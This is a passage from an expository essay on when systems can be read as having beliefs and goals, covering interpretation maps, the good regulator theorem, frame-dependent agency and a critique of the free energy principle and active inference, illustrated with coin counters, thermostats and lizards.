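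This reading is also far from unique. We could read (*a*, *b*) as Beta(*a*+5, *b*+5), the belief of someone who strongly suspected at the start that the coin was fair. The first head then moves the mean only from 1/2 to 7/13, or about 0.54, but the distributions still match at every step. Virgo and colleagues describe a third reading, in which the coin is one of two kinds, landing heads either 75 or 25 per cent of the time. Each head triples the odds that it is the 75 per cent kind and each tail divides them by three, so only the difference between the counts matters. The probability of that kind is therefore 3/4 at both (2, 1) and (11, 10), whereas the original reading gives means of 2/3 and 11/21.

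We could not tell which of these is correct by inspecting the device. The paper leaves open the possibility that facts about the device's history, such as what its designer intended, might tell us.

Some readings fail, however. Suppose each count stops at 3. When the device is at (3, 1) and the coin lands heads, it stays at (3, 1). Updating Beta(3, 1) on heads gives Beta(4, 1), with a mean of 4/5, but the first map still assigns Beta(3, 1), with a mean of 3/4. The device therefore can't be a consistent reasoner under the first map, and the second map fails at the same step.

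### Ways to pass too easily

The authors point out a gap in the definition. If the attributed belief assigns an input zero probability, Bayes' rule does not determine the next belief, so the definition allows any new belief. They call such inputs subjectively impossible.

This gap lets us give a consistent reading of the counter that stops at 3. Suppose the reasoner assumes that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and read (1, 1) as an even chance of each. After one head, the reasoner is certain that the coin has two heads. Further heads should not change this belief, so it no longer matters that the count stops. If a tail then turns up, the reasoner has seen something it thought impossible, and we may assign it any belief we like. We can assign "two heads" to every state in which both counts have passed 1, which makes the reading consistent, though anyone watching an ordinary coin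 would find it absurd.

Other readings pass because the evidence has no bearing on the belief. We could read every state of the counter as the belief that there is an even chance the coin's mint had an odd number of employees. Tosses are not evidence about the number of employees, so a rational observer would never change this belief, and it stays the same in every state of the counter. We can give every machine some reading of this kind.

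The definition can also be too strict. Suppose a machine is so noisy that any state might follow any other, whatever the input. The same input from the same state could then lead to any state, so all states must carry the same posterior, and only trivial readings remain. Virgo and colleagues show that this depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. A counter with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any other state would lose the Beta reading. Real nervous systems are noisy, so anyone applying the idea to a lizard needs a version that tolerates approximation. Virgo and colleagues expect such a version to exist but do not supply one.

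A consistent belief can also be wrong. If we fed the first counter a strict alternation of heads and tails, it would move towards near-certainty that the coin was fair, and its beliefs would never reflect the pattern. Those beliefs would still be consistent, because the definition of consistency involves only how the machine works and the observer's model. The FEP literature has a similar construction, but it takes the model from the system's actual surroundings.

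### Adding goals

A reasoner of this sort only receives inputs. To read a system as an agent, we also have to interpret its actions. Biehl and Virgo (2022) did this in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, using the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard description of decisions under uncertainty. A POMDP consists of a hidden state of the world, actions that may change that state, inputs that give clues to it, and a reward that depends on the hidden state and the action. The best action is the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and it depends only on what the agent currently believes.

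On their definition, a system can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if the beliefs attributed to its states update by Bayes' rule, taking account of the system's own actions, and if in every state it outputs the optimal action for the belief attributed to that state.

Suppose our counter also calls the next toss, and calls heads whenever *a* is more than twice *b*. We attribute to it a reward of 1 for correctly calling heads and 2 for correctly calling tails. If the probability of heads is *p*, the expected reward is *p* for calling heads and 2(1 − *p*) for calling tails, so heads is the better call when *p* is above 2/3. Under the first map, *p* is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which exceeds 2/3 exactly when *a* is more than twice *b*. The counter therefore acts optimally in every state.

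Under the second map, it does not. At (3, 1) the probability of heads would be 8/14, or about 0.57, and tails would be the better call, but the device calls heads. We can therefore use the device's actions to distinguish two readings that we could not distinguish from its internal changes alone. This depends on the reward we assume, though. An observer could keep the second map by assuming a stranger reward whose size varied with the coin's bias in just the right way, and the device never receives any reward that could show which assumption is correct.

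The coin example is easy because the device's calls don't affect the coin. Biehl and Virgo also built a machine for a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978, in which actions do change the hidden state. The machine stores one number between 0 and 1, updates it after each input, and takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. If we read the number as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states, both conditions hold.

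Biehl and Virgo assume that we already know the system's internal workings, which they admit is a strong assumption, and ask whether a reading in terms of beliefs and goals is consistent with those workings. Dennett's test, by contrast, is predictive success. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, a single suboptimal move rules out a reading. They say they chose their assumptions for precision, not because the assumptions suit living organisms.

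### Reading goals from behaviour alone

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) and its mathematical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), instead leave out internal states and describe a system only by how likely it is to produce each output after any history of inputs and outputs. The observer then imagines an environment for the system and an event that counts as success. If no other behaviour would give a higher chance of succeeding at least once, the observer may attribute to the system the belief that it is in that environment and the goal of bringing about that event.

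McGregor and colleagues proved that any deterministic system, meaning one whose inputs fix its behaviour, can be read as having beliefs and goals for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. For a lizard that always leaves the hot box after ten minutes, we imagine a world in which doing anything else makes success permanently impossible. They also proved that this works for no other systems. A system that behaves randomly is a mixture of deterministic ones, each of which would have to do just as well, so its behaviour cannot be the only optimal one.

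They call this a no-go theorem "in a sense", because it undermines the hope of telling agents from non-agents by whether their behaviour is optimal for something. It makes Dennett's lectern example mathematically precise, since any lectern can be read as perfectly rational if we attribute to it the belief that moving would ruin its plans.

The beliefs an observer infers from an agent's behaviour also depend on how the observer describes the agent's goal. Suppose an agent's goal is to succeed once, and further successes don't count. If its first attempt succeeds, it enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. If the attempt fails, it enters room Y, where action B would bring its first. The rooms look identical. Even if the agent lands in X nine times out of ten, it should always choose B, because it has nothing left to gain in X. An observer could therefore take the agent to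 be certain that it is in Y, even though the evidence favours X. McGregor and colleagues show that such attributed beliefs update by a modified Bayes' rule, which assumes at each step that the agent has not yet succeeded. The observer can restore the ordinary rule by changing the goal it attributes to the agent so that a second success never happens.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behavioural accounts in general are circular. If we infer agency only from outward behaviour, behaviour becomes the mark of agency, even though it can easily mislead us about what is happening inside. This is a fair objection to using such an account to detect agents, but McGregor and colleagues set out to say what it means to treat something as an agent, and take no position on which systems really are agents. They also concede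 that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another, so it can't yet express what is wrong with attributing beliefs and goals to the lectern.

### Every good regulator

An older tradition tried to do without the observer. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper whose title became a slogan, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They defined a regulator as something that responds to a system's state so as to keep the outcome as predictable as possible. If regulators had to be models, then anything that kept a room or a body at a steady temperature would contain a model of what it controlled, whether or not anyone described it that way.

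The theorem covers only regulators that are both successful and as simple as possible. Where two responses to a state would work equally well, the simplest regulator always uses the same one. It therefore has one response to each state of the system, and this mapping from states to responses is the "model". *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that the mapping may be constant. For example, if one valve setting works in all weather, a valve stuck at that setting counts as a model of the weather. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought that the theorem's original paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen in mathematics, because "making a model" usually means reconstructing the system's variables internally. He argued that an information bottleneck can force a regulator to do that, but the original theorem does not include this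 condition.

Control engineers have their own version, the internal model principle, which also needs extra assumptions. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) showed that when a controller has a model in the engineers' sense, it can also be read as updating beliefs. But the controller's inputs never affect these updates, much as a clock keeps track of the sun without measuring its position.

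Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, removed the extra assumptions by changing what counts as a model. They returned to interpretation maps, but replaced probabilities with possibilities, so that a belief is the set of states that the world might be in. To update a belief, one works out where each state in the set would lead given the agent's action, then discards the resulting states that don't fit what the agent observes next. The updated set may be larger than the evidence requires, which amounts to forgetting, but it must include every state that is still possible.

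The theorem also uses a *good set*, which contains every combination of agent state and world state that the observer counts as satisfactory. A *regulating set* is a non-empty collection of good combinations that the system never leaves once it is inside. An agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

1. Choose a regulating set. For each state of the agent, let its belief be the set of world states paired with it in the regulating set.
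2. Suppose the agent is in some state and the world is in one of the states it believes possible. This pair is in the regulating set. After one step, the new pair must be in the set too, because the system never leaves it. So the new state of the world is among those the agent now believes possible.
3. This holds for every world state the agent believed possible, so the update never drops one that the evidence leaves open. The beliefs are consistent.
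4. Every pair in the regulating set is good. In each state, therefore, the agent believes that the world is in a condition that satisfies its goal.

Conversely, consistent beliefs of this kind imply a regulating set. A system is therefore a good regulator exactly when it can be read as an agent that believes its goal is met and continues to believe it.

### The thermostat, the doorstop and the detective

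Even a thermostat can be read as having beliefs and goals. Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. We want the room to stay between 19 and 21 degrees.

| Heater and room now | Room next | Heater next |
|---|---|---|
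| on, 19 | 20 | on |
| on, 20 | 21 | off |
| off, 21 | 20 | off |
| off, 20 | 19 | on |

These four combinations lead only to one another, so they form a regulating set. In this set, "on" occurs only with 19 and 20, so we read it as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20. Likewise, we read "off" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21.

Suppose the heater is on. A person who believed the room was at 19 or 20 would expect it to be at 20 or 21 one step later. If the thermometer then shows 21, the heater goes off, and the new belief, "20 or 21", includes the true temperature. If it shows 20, the heater stays on, and the belief is again "19 or 20". The person would now know the room was at exactly 20, but the thermostat has only two states and can't keep that detail, which is why the theorem has to allow forgetting. The updates work the same way when the heater is off.

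Some ways of reading the thermostat as having beliefs and goals fail. If we take "on" to mean that the room is at exactly 19, one step later the room will be at 20 with the heater still on, and the belief will be false. If we take both states to mean that the room could be at any temperature, the belief updates consistently, but the thermostat no longer believes that its goal is met. If the heater jams on, the room heats up without limit, so there is no regulating set and we can't read the thermostat as successfully keeping the room between 19 and 21.

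The theorem also applies to systems that regulate themselves. The good set can concern a lizard's body temperature, but the beliefs are still about its surroundings. So a lizard that keeps its temperature within a workable range has beliefs about the outside world in this sense, whether it learned to move between sun and shade by RL or hatched with a fixed rule. The reading is available in both cases, so it isn't evidence for either.

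Virgo and colleagues give a more extreme example, a doorstop, which has only one state and does its job of holding a door open just by being there. It passes the test. The belief attributed to it is that the world is somewhere in the regulating set, and since the world never leaves that set, the belief never needs to change. The regulating set may be extremely complicated, but all the complication is in the observer's description, much as all the computation in Putnam's example was in the mapping.

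A contrasting example is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective also passes, but the beliefs attributed to the detective change with the detective's state. When a witness clears the cook, the detective's new state corresponds to a shorter list of suspects, and the detective acts on this by questioning somebody else. The thermostat falls between these two cases because its beliefs change, but it has only two possible beliefs.

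### What the observer chooses

In 1970 the model was assumed to be a property of the regulator, but in the 2025 theorem it depends on the observer's decisions about where to draw the agent's boundary, what to count as its goal, and how to interpret the agent as achieving that goal.

The thermostat illustrates the third, which is the least obvious. Suppose we widen the goal to any temperature from 18 to 22. The old regulating set still qualifies, so "on" can still mean "19 or 20". But a larger regulating set now qualifies too, which includes unlucky starts such as the heater being on when the room is at 21. Using that set, "on" means "anywhere from 18 to 21". The device and the goal are the same in both cases, but the beliefs we attribute to the device are different.

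Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this kind of relativity affects agency in general. They start from the view that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a commitment the observer must make, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

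In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, we can draw the boundary so that the stick is part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include in the analysis. We also need some principle for saying which goals are meaningful, because we can find a goal for anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Adaptation depends on what counts as a change. A lizard that hatched with a fixed policy behaves differently in hot and cold places, so it is adaptive if any change in behaviour counts, but not if the policy itself has to change.

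The comparison with physics is helpful up to a point. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we have decided, the answer is a matter of fact. Curtis-Trudel made a similar point about counting playing cards. Physics, however, has exact rules for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another. Nobody has such rules for agency, and Abel and colleagues say they have yet to define a frame precisely or prove their claim. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that an observer has to choose, and some options can still be better than others. For example, a biologist who draws the lizard's boundary at its skin has reasons that would not support drawing it around the lizard and part of a nearby rock.

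### Whether this answers the charge of imposing

Virgo and colleagues accept the word "imposed", which Leventov used against Byrnes, and write that models "are imposed on" a system "from outside". But they add that the patterns in the system's dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. The observer therefore chooses among the interpretations that the dynamics allow.

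This is a good answer to the suspicion that any system can be given any reading, because the counter that stops at 3 cannot have the Beta reading, whatever the observer prefers. It also gives Byrnes part of the counterexample he asked Leventov for. The jammed heater is a clear negative case for the weaker claim that a device has beliefs and keeps its goal satisfied, provided the goal is a room between 19 and 21 degrees. It is only part of the counterexample because active inference requires more of an agent than the theorem does.

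It is a weaker answer to someone who asks why we chose *this* reading. The counter's dynamics support the claim that it keeps separate tallies of heads and tails, but not the claim that it began with a strong suspicion that the coin was fair, since a reading without that suspicion fits equally well. So the observer imposes the suspicion but not the tallies, whereas with the doorstop the observer imposes nearly everything.

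Interpretationism is the view that a system has certain beliefs if we can suitably interpret it as having them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a pure version, on which being interpretable is enough, from a supplemented version, which adds further conditions. If a system counted as interpretable whenever its behaviour was consistent with having certain beliefs, the pure version would attribute beliefs even to doorstops. Dennett holds a supplemented version, since he requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

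The mathematics lacks a measure of how far a reading is from trivial. A natural candidate is the amount of information that the system's state carries about the world, but this can rank systems wrongly. In the thermostat's cycle, the room is at 19 for a quarter of the time, at 20 for half and at 21 for a quarter, so specifying the temperature takes 1.5 bits on average. Knowing whether the heater is on leaves two equally likely temperatures, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The thermostat's state therefore carries half a bit and the doorstop's carries none, which is the right order. But a pebble on the shelf that always took on the temperature of the room would carry all 1.5 bits, so the measure would rank its claim to have beliefs above the thermostat's.

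The pebble does nothing with its information. If we switched the thermostat's heater off when the room was at 19, the room would cool to 18, which is outside the range, whereas warming the pebble would not affect anything we care about. A good measure would presumably have to include how much the system's success depends on its being in the right state. Virgo and colleagues mean something like this when they describe the detective as "intertwined" with the environment, but they have not defined the term.

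They mention other ways of reducing the observer's role. One could study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set together, or score the choices numerically. One could also use biology and define the good set as all the states in which the organism still exists. The observer would then no longer choose the goal, but this definition fits badly with a lizard that risks its life to reach a mate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on such questions, lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as still to be found.

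### Third step: say what would change the belief

Anyone who attributes beliefs or goals to a system should therefore state the three choices first, and then the belief that goes with each internal state. They should then name an input that ought to change the belief and check whether the state changes accordingly. If no input would change the state, the system may be an inert object, such as a doorstop.

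Someone might say that a blue-tongued lizard in the 1967 experiment leaves the hot end because it believes the other end is cooler. We could test this by heating both ends to 45 degrees, so that the lizard crosses over and finds no relief. If it believed with a probability of 0.9 that the far end was cool, that probability should now fall sharply, and whatever brain state carried the belief should change. If that state stays the same and the lizard keeps crossing back and forth all afternoon, the attribution was wrong, and "leave when hot" describes the animal better.

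The observer could still reply that the lizard was *certain* the far end was cool. Finding it hot would then be subjectively impossible, and the definition would permit any belief afterwards. To rule out this reply, we should require before the trial that the attributed belief give nonzero probability to every input the lizard might actually receive.

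## What the free energy principle says about a system, and what it leaves open

An observer who describes a thermostat as having beliefs has to choose what its states mean. The free energy principle (FEP), which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed, leaves the observer less choice. According to the FEP, we can describe any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings as holding beliefs about them, and the statistics of the system and its surroundings determine what those beliefs are. Active inference, the theory Leventov applied to Byrnes's lizard, uses much of the same mathematics but adds assumptions. Many of the claims people make for the FEP depend on those assumptions, so it helps to start from the quantity both theories share.

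### Variational free energy

Variational free energy measures how badly a belief fits an observation. *Free energy* (Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff, 2022) introduces it with a cat that is always in either the kitchen or the bedroom and always either meowing or purring. Its owner's tally shows that it is meowing in the kitchen 40 per cent of the time, purring in the kitchen 20 per cent, meowing in the bedroom 10 per cent and purring in the bedroom 30 per cent. This tally is a generative model because it gives the probability of every combination of hidden state and observation.

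The owner, sitting in the living room, hears a meow. Let *s* be the cat's location, *o* the noise, and *q*(*s*) the owner's new belief about the location. The free energy of that belief is

*F* = KL[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)] − ln *p*(*o*)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *q*(*s*) × ln(*q*(*s*) / *p*(*s* | *o*)) over all the hidden states. It measures how far the owner's belief is from the one given by Bayes' rule, and is zero only when the two agree. The second term is the surprise of the observation, which increases as the noise becomes less probable. Half of the cat's noises are meows, so the surprise of a meow is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) By Bayes' rule, the probability of the kitchen given a meow is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

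| Belief that the cat is in the kitchen | Divergence from Bayes' rule | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, as before the meow | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.798 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |

The cat's owner could have used Bayes' rule directly. Free energy is useful when there are too many hidden states to add up the probabilities and find *p*(*o*). We can also write *F* using only *q*(*s*) and the generative model, so a statistician can compare candidate beliefs without knowing *p*(*o*) and keep the one with the lowest *F*. This method, called variational inference, is standard in machine learning.

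Revising the belief can shrink only the first term. Reducing the surprise requires acting to get a more probable observation, which is how a theory of inference can also become a theory of action. The cat's owner cannot reduce the surprise this way, because meows and purrs are equally common, but an animal that is colder than usual can, by moving somewhere warm.

### From a boundary to a belief

The FEP applies to systems with a Markov blanket, an idea Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. The Markov blanket of a variable is the set of other variables that, once you know them, leave nothing more to learn about it from the rest. Friston divides the world into a system's internal states, the external states around it and the blanket between them. *First principles in the life sciences* (Colombo and Wright, 2018) gives the example of a cell. The acidity of the water is external, the concentration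 of chemicals in the cell is internal, and the water affects the chemicals through receptors in the membrane. If the receptors are part of a Markov blanket, then once we know the state of the whole blanket, measuring the chemicals gives us no more information about the water.

*A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2025) goes from such a boundary to a belief in a few steps. A stone can serve as an example, since Leventov accepted that the FEP covers even rocks. The stone's core is internal, the air is external and the stone's surface is the blanket. Suppose the temperatures of all three vary in a steady pattern over time.

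1. For each surface temperature, find the average temperature of the core and of the air. Say that when the surface is at 20 degrees, the core averages 18 and the air 24, and that when the surface is at 25, the core averages 22 and the air 30.
2. Find a function that turns the core's average into the air's. Here, multiplying by 1.5 and subtracting 3 works for both pairs.
3. Read each core temperature as a belief about the air, centred on the value this function gives. A core at 20 degrees "believes" that the air is at about 27. Give the belief the same spread as the air's actual temperatures have for a given surface temperature.
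4. When the core is at its average for the current surface temperature, this belief matches the true distribution of air temperatures given the surface. The first term of *F* is then zero, and *F* equals the surprise.
5. Random disturbances push the stone into improbable states, and it tends to drift back towards probable ones. Its surprise therefore tends to fall. Close to the most probable state, we can write the same drift as a fall in *F*.

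A statistician doing variational inference also lowers *F*, and so defenders of the FEP say that the core infers the temperature of the air.

The averages fix the function, which rules out some of the things we could say about the counter in the coin example. We can't decide, for instance, that the stone has beliefs about the number of employees at a mint. The construction can also fail, because a boundary alone doesn't guarantee that the inside tracks the outside. The contents of a perfect vacuum flask might stay at 18 degrees whatever the temperature of its surface, and no function turns 18 into both 24 and 30.

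But nothing in the stone calculates a free energy, and Ramstead and colleagues agree. They call the inference a "useful explanatory fiction", which the object may or may not entertain. They also say that the generative model belongs to the scientist and that the FEP does not assume the brain encodes it. Since they treat internal states as hidden behind the blanket by definition, they think we may give any account of those states that the observable evidence supports well enough.

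In the terms of the lizard dispute, this is a general principle that justifies an as-if claim. Ramstead and colleagues' account would be just as true of Byrnes's PPO lizard as of one with a completely different brain, so we can't use it to determine which lizard we have.

### What active inference adds

The beliefs in the stone example are about the present, and the stone doesn't choose anything. Active inference adds Leventov's two assumptions, that the agent has beliefs about the future and that it acts on them. More exactly, it selects the action with the lowest *expected* free energy. In the version that Mann and colleagues give, the expected free energy of an action *a* is

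*G*(*a*) = KL[*q*(*s* | *a*) ‖ *p*(*s*)] + Σ *q*(*s* | *a*) × *H*(*s*)

Here *q*(*s* | *a*) is the distribution of states the agent expects if it does *a*, and *p*(*s*) is now the distribution of states it prefers. *H*(*s*) is the average surprise of the observations that a state produces, so the second term penalises actions that lead to states where observations are hard to predict.

Suppose the owner can carry the cat to either room. If she puts it in the kitchen, it will be there with probability 0.9. If she puts it in the bedroom, it wanders and is equally likely to be in either room. Her tally had the cat in the kitchen 60 per cent of the time, and active inference treats this as her preference. The two terms are 0.23 and 0.63 for the kitchen, a total of 0.86, and 0.02 and 0.60 for the bedroom, a total of 0.62. The bedroom's total is lower because an even split is closer to 60–40 than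 90–10 is, so according to active inference she should put the cat there. If she simply valued having the cat in the kitchen, as in ordinary decision theory, she would put it in the kitchen. The two theories predict different choices, so active inference could turn out to be wrong about her.

The example also shows the theory's oddest feature, which is that it treats a record of where the cat has been as a statement of where its owner wants it. In December 2024 Byrnes added to his original criticisms the objection that we can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. A lizard on a cold morning may want to be warm while fully expecting to be cold until the sun comes up.

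Defenders usually appeal to evolution. An animal's ancestors all survived long enough to breed, so the states they were often in are generally good for it too. Mann and colleagues don't think this shows that an organism which appears to minimise free energy does so in the same sense as a system that really uses a generative model. Following one's ancestors can also be a mistake. Colombo and Wright repeat a question from the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who asked whether the first amphibian to leave the water should have dived back in.

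Leventov himself doubted that active inference follows from the FEP. He was not convinced by the usual step from beliefs about the present to choices about the future, and preferred to treat active inference as a theory "merely inspired by the FEP". He was unsure what to make of an experiment in which neurons in a dish appeared to learn the video game Pong, but thought it might support this step. If he is right, a proof of the FEP gives us no reason to believe that lizards do active inference, and a successful active inference model of a lizard is no evidence for the FEP.

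### An animal at 35 degrees

Body temperature is the standard example of what free energy is supposed to explain. Suppose that an animal's preferred temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 37 degrees and a variance of 1, and that it senses its temperature *T* exactly. The first term of *F* is then zero. The surprise is

(*T* − 37)² / 2 + 0.92

The surprise is at its minimum of 0.92 nats at 37 degrees. It is 0.125 nats above the minimum at 36.5 degrees and 2 nats above it at 35 degrees.

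To reduce its surprise, the animal can warm itself at a rate proportional to the slope of this curve, which is *T* − 37. It then warms itself four times as fast at 35 degrees as at 36.5. Engineers call this proportional control, because the correction is proportional to the error. Raising the variance to 4 cuts the slope to a quarter, which has the same effect as cutting the controller's gain to a quarter.

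We can also reverse the sign and call the result a reward, −(*T* − 37)²/2, which is −2 at 35 degrees and −0.125 at 36.5. In June 2026 Byrnes revised his lizard example to use nearly this reward, the negative squared distance between the lizard's internal temperature and a set point. His version leaves out the division by 2, but doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. The control engineer and the RL researcher therefore predict everything that the free-energy description predicts here.

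Active inference can make a distinctive prediction if we add an assumption about perception. Suppose that the animal's thermometer has an error variance of 1 and reads 35. If the preference for 37 also serves as the animal's prior belief, with the same variance, Bayes' rule puts its estimate halfway between the two, at 36. If the animal acted on that estimate, it would warm itself half as hard as it would if it trusted the reading. An RL agent that kept its reward separate from its estimate of the temperature would have no such reason to shift the estimate towards 37. An experimenter could look for this bias. But a defender of active inference could avoid the prediction by giving the animal one distribution for what it expects now and another for what it prefers later. The theory would then do less to unify belief and desire.

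Mann and colleagues simulated an even simpler agent, which dies if its temperature moves more than three units from zero. An outside condition pushes the temperature up or down by one unit at each step, and the agent can set that condition with 95 per cent reliability. One version of the agent always acted to push the temperature back towards zero, and its free energy stayed at around 2 nats. Another acted at random and died after 80 steps, at which point its free energy became infinite.

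Both outside conditions in this simulation went with the same preferred temperatures, so swapping a belief in one for an equally confident belief in the other left *F* unchanged. Mann and colleagues say that the belief makes no difference at all, but a more confident belief gives a higher *F*. The free energy became infinite only because they had given fatal temperatures a probability of zero. The resulting lesson, which they call "rather banal", is that systems can only ever occupy survivable states.

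They also ask why we should say that organisms minimise free energy in particular. The usual answer is that organisms can't minimise surprise directly, so they minimise *F*, which is never smaller than surprise. But surprise plus any non-negative quantity is also never smaller than surprise. It also isn't obvious that organisms need a substitute, since surprise is hard to calculate only for some kinds of generative model, and the animal with the exact thermometer doesn't need one.

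### Reinforcement learning as a limiting case

Leventov based his claim that RL is a limiting case of active inference on *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (Barp, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022). The paper shows that active inference becomes maximum-entropy RL when certain kinds of randomness disappear. In maximum-entropy RL, the agent gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied, on top of the usual reward.

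The formula for *G* shows roughly how this works. If every state produces one definite observation, *H*(*s*) is zero and only the first term is left. Minimising that term is the same as maximising the expected value of ln *p*(*s*) plus the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how varied they are. If we treat ln *p*(*s*) as the reward, and each action leads to its own definite outcome, the entropy of the outcomes equals the entropy of the actions, and minimising *G* amounts to maximum-entropy RL.

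Suppose a lizard can go to a warm rock or a cool one, with preferences of 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cool. *G* is lowest if it picks the warm rock nine times out of ten. A maximum-entropy RL agent with rewards of ln 0.9 and ln 0.1 does the same. An ordinary RL agent would go to the warm rock every time, and we can bring the maximum-entropy agent as close to that as we like by shrinking its bonus for variety relative to the rewards.

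This is a real mathematical connection, but it gives us little reason to choose active inference for the lizard. The result relates the two kinds of agent's objectives, not the steps by which they pursue them. For example, PPO's penalty for changing the policy too quickly doesn't appear in *G*. Leventov suggested that the result spares us from deciding whether a lizard is an RL agent or an active inference agent. It does if we only want to know which objective fits the lizard's choices, but Byrnes was asking what its neurons do.

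The containment is also less one-sided than Leventov suggested. For single choices like these, the second term of *G* is the average of a number, *H*(*s*), that depends only on the state. An RL designer can therefore subtract *H*(*s*) from each state's reward, keep the bonus for varied outcomes, and get the same choices as active inference, even when observations are unreliable. Jeff Beck, who defended the FEP in the same discussion, said more generally that we can translate either kind of agent into the other by choosing a suitable reward function and method of inference. He thought the choice between them should depend on what we already know and what we are trying to do.

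### Whether the principle is a tautology

Byrnes's best-known complaint is that the FEP is an unfalsifiable tautology, in the sense that every proven theorem is one, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Anything that follows from the FEP also follows from the premises used to prove it, so nobody needs to mention the FEP unless it makes the reasoning easier.

Colombo and Wright describe an example of Friston's in which an ordinary snowflake drifts into warm air and melts, whereas an imaginary one with wings could stay intact by flying somewhere cold. To conclude from this that anything that persists must act on its surroundings to stay intact, we need the further premise that the surroundings are dangerous. Byrnes's test, which is to imagine something simple that persists without the property in question, shows why. A wingless snowflake in a place that never thaws persists without doing anything.

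One reader objected that Byrnes's complaints would also count against Hamiltonian mechanics, which derives a system's motion from a formula for its energy. Hamiltonian mechanics applies to everything from atoms to stars, and no experiment on a single star could refute the general method. Byrnes replied that physicists who tried to avoid it would keep running into it in practical problems. He said the same of Noether's theorem, by which a system conserves a quantity for each continuous symmetry of the laws governing it. For example, a molecule floating in empty space behaves the same way whichever direction it faces, so it conserves angular momentum. Proving this without Noether's theorem would take at least as long as proving the theorem first.

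He also pointed out that nobody says stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics. Writers on the FEP do say that an agent learns an internal model of its surroundings in order to minimise free energy, but whether an agent learns such a model is a separate fact about that agent.

Defenders of the FEP largely accept the comparison with mathematics. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised June 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston say that trying to falsify the FEP would be like trying to falsify calculus. Experiments can refute only the particular models that people build with it, and they concede that most of the explanation comes from the particular model.

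Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, makes the same point with the equations that Alfred Lotka proposed in 1910 for chemical reactions. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish flourished in the Adriatic when fishing nearly stopped during the First World War. The equations alone are about neither chemicals nor fish, so they can't be true or false of either. Andrews wants to use the name "free energy principle" only for the mathematics, accepts that the principle then has no empirical content, and denies that this is a fault.

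That seems the best way to defend the FEP against the charge of tautology, but it has a drawback. Andrews observes that people have built both dualist and materialist models on the FEP, and models with and without representations of the world in the brain. If all of these are equally good uses of the mathematics, the mathematics gives no reason to prefer any of them over its rivals.

The title of Ramstead and colleagues' paper refers to a different charge, that users of the FEP mistake their map for the territory. According to this charge, scientists describe an organism as though it made inferences and then come to believe that it really does. The reply is that the FEP describes things that behave "as if" they were maps of their surroundings, which does not imply that they literally are. This qualification answers the charge, as long as people keep it in mind when they talk about brains.

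Ramstead and colleagues then make a much stronger claim, that a model built with the FEP is the optimal model of a system given what we know. They rely on the principle of maximum entropy, under which we choose the most spread-out probability distribution that fits the known facts. If all we know about an animal's temperature is that it has a mean of 37 degrees and a variance of 1, we get the normal distribution we used above. This distribution is optimal in the sense that it adds no unsupported assumptions. But it contains no information about how the animal keeps warm, and Ramstead and colleagues agree that a model with the wrong constraints can still give the wrong results.

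Beck's more interesting defence was that the FEP is *meant* to be a definition, in the language of physics, of what a thing is, and eventually of what an agent or a belief is. He compared this with set theory. Mathematicians thought it obvious that every property defines a set until Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, which contains itself if and only if it doesn't. They found the contradiction only because they were trying to be precise, and our ordinary notion of belief might contain one too.

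A definition can be bad even though it can't be false. Byrnes said he would be interested in a definition of "agent" that included people and excluded rocks and flames. The FEP doesn't yet provide one, since it covers stones. It also defines a kind of thing by the states it typically occupies, which makes it awkward to call a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes the same animal. Colombo and Wright note that metamorphosis may still be consistent with the FEP, presumably if we count both stages among the animal's typical states. But we would then have to decide which changes an animal can survive before applying the mathematics.

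### Whether the theorem holds

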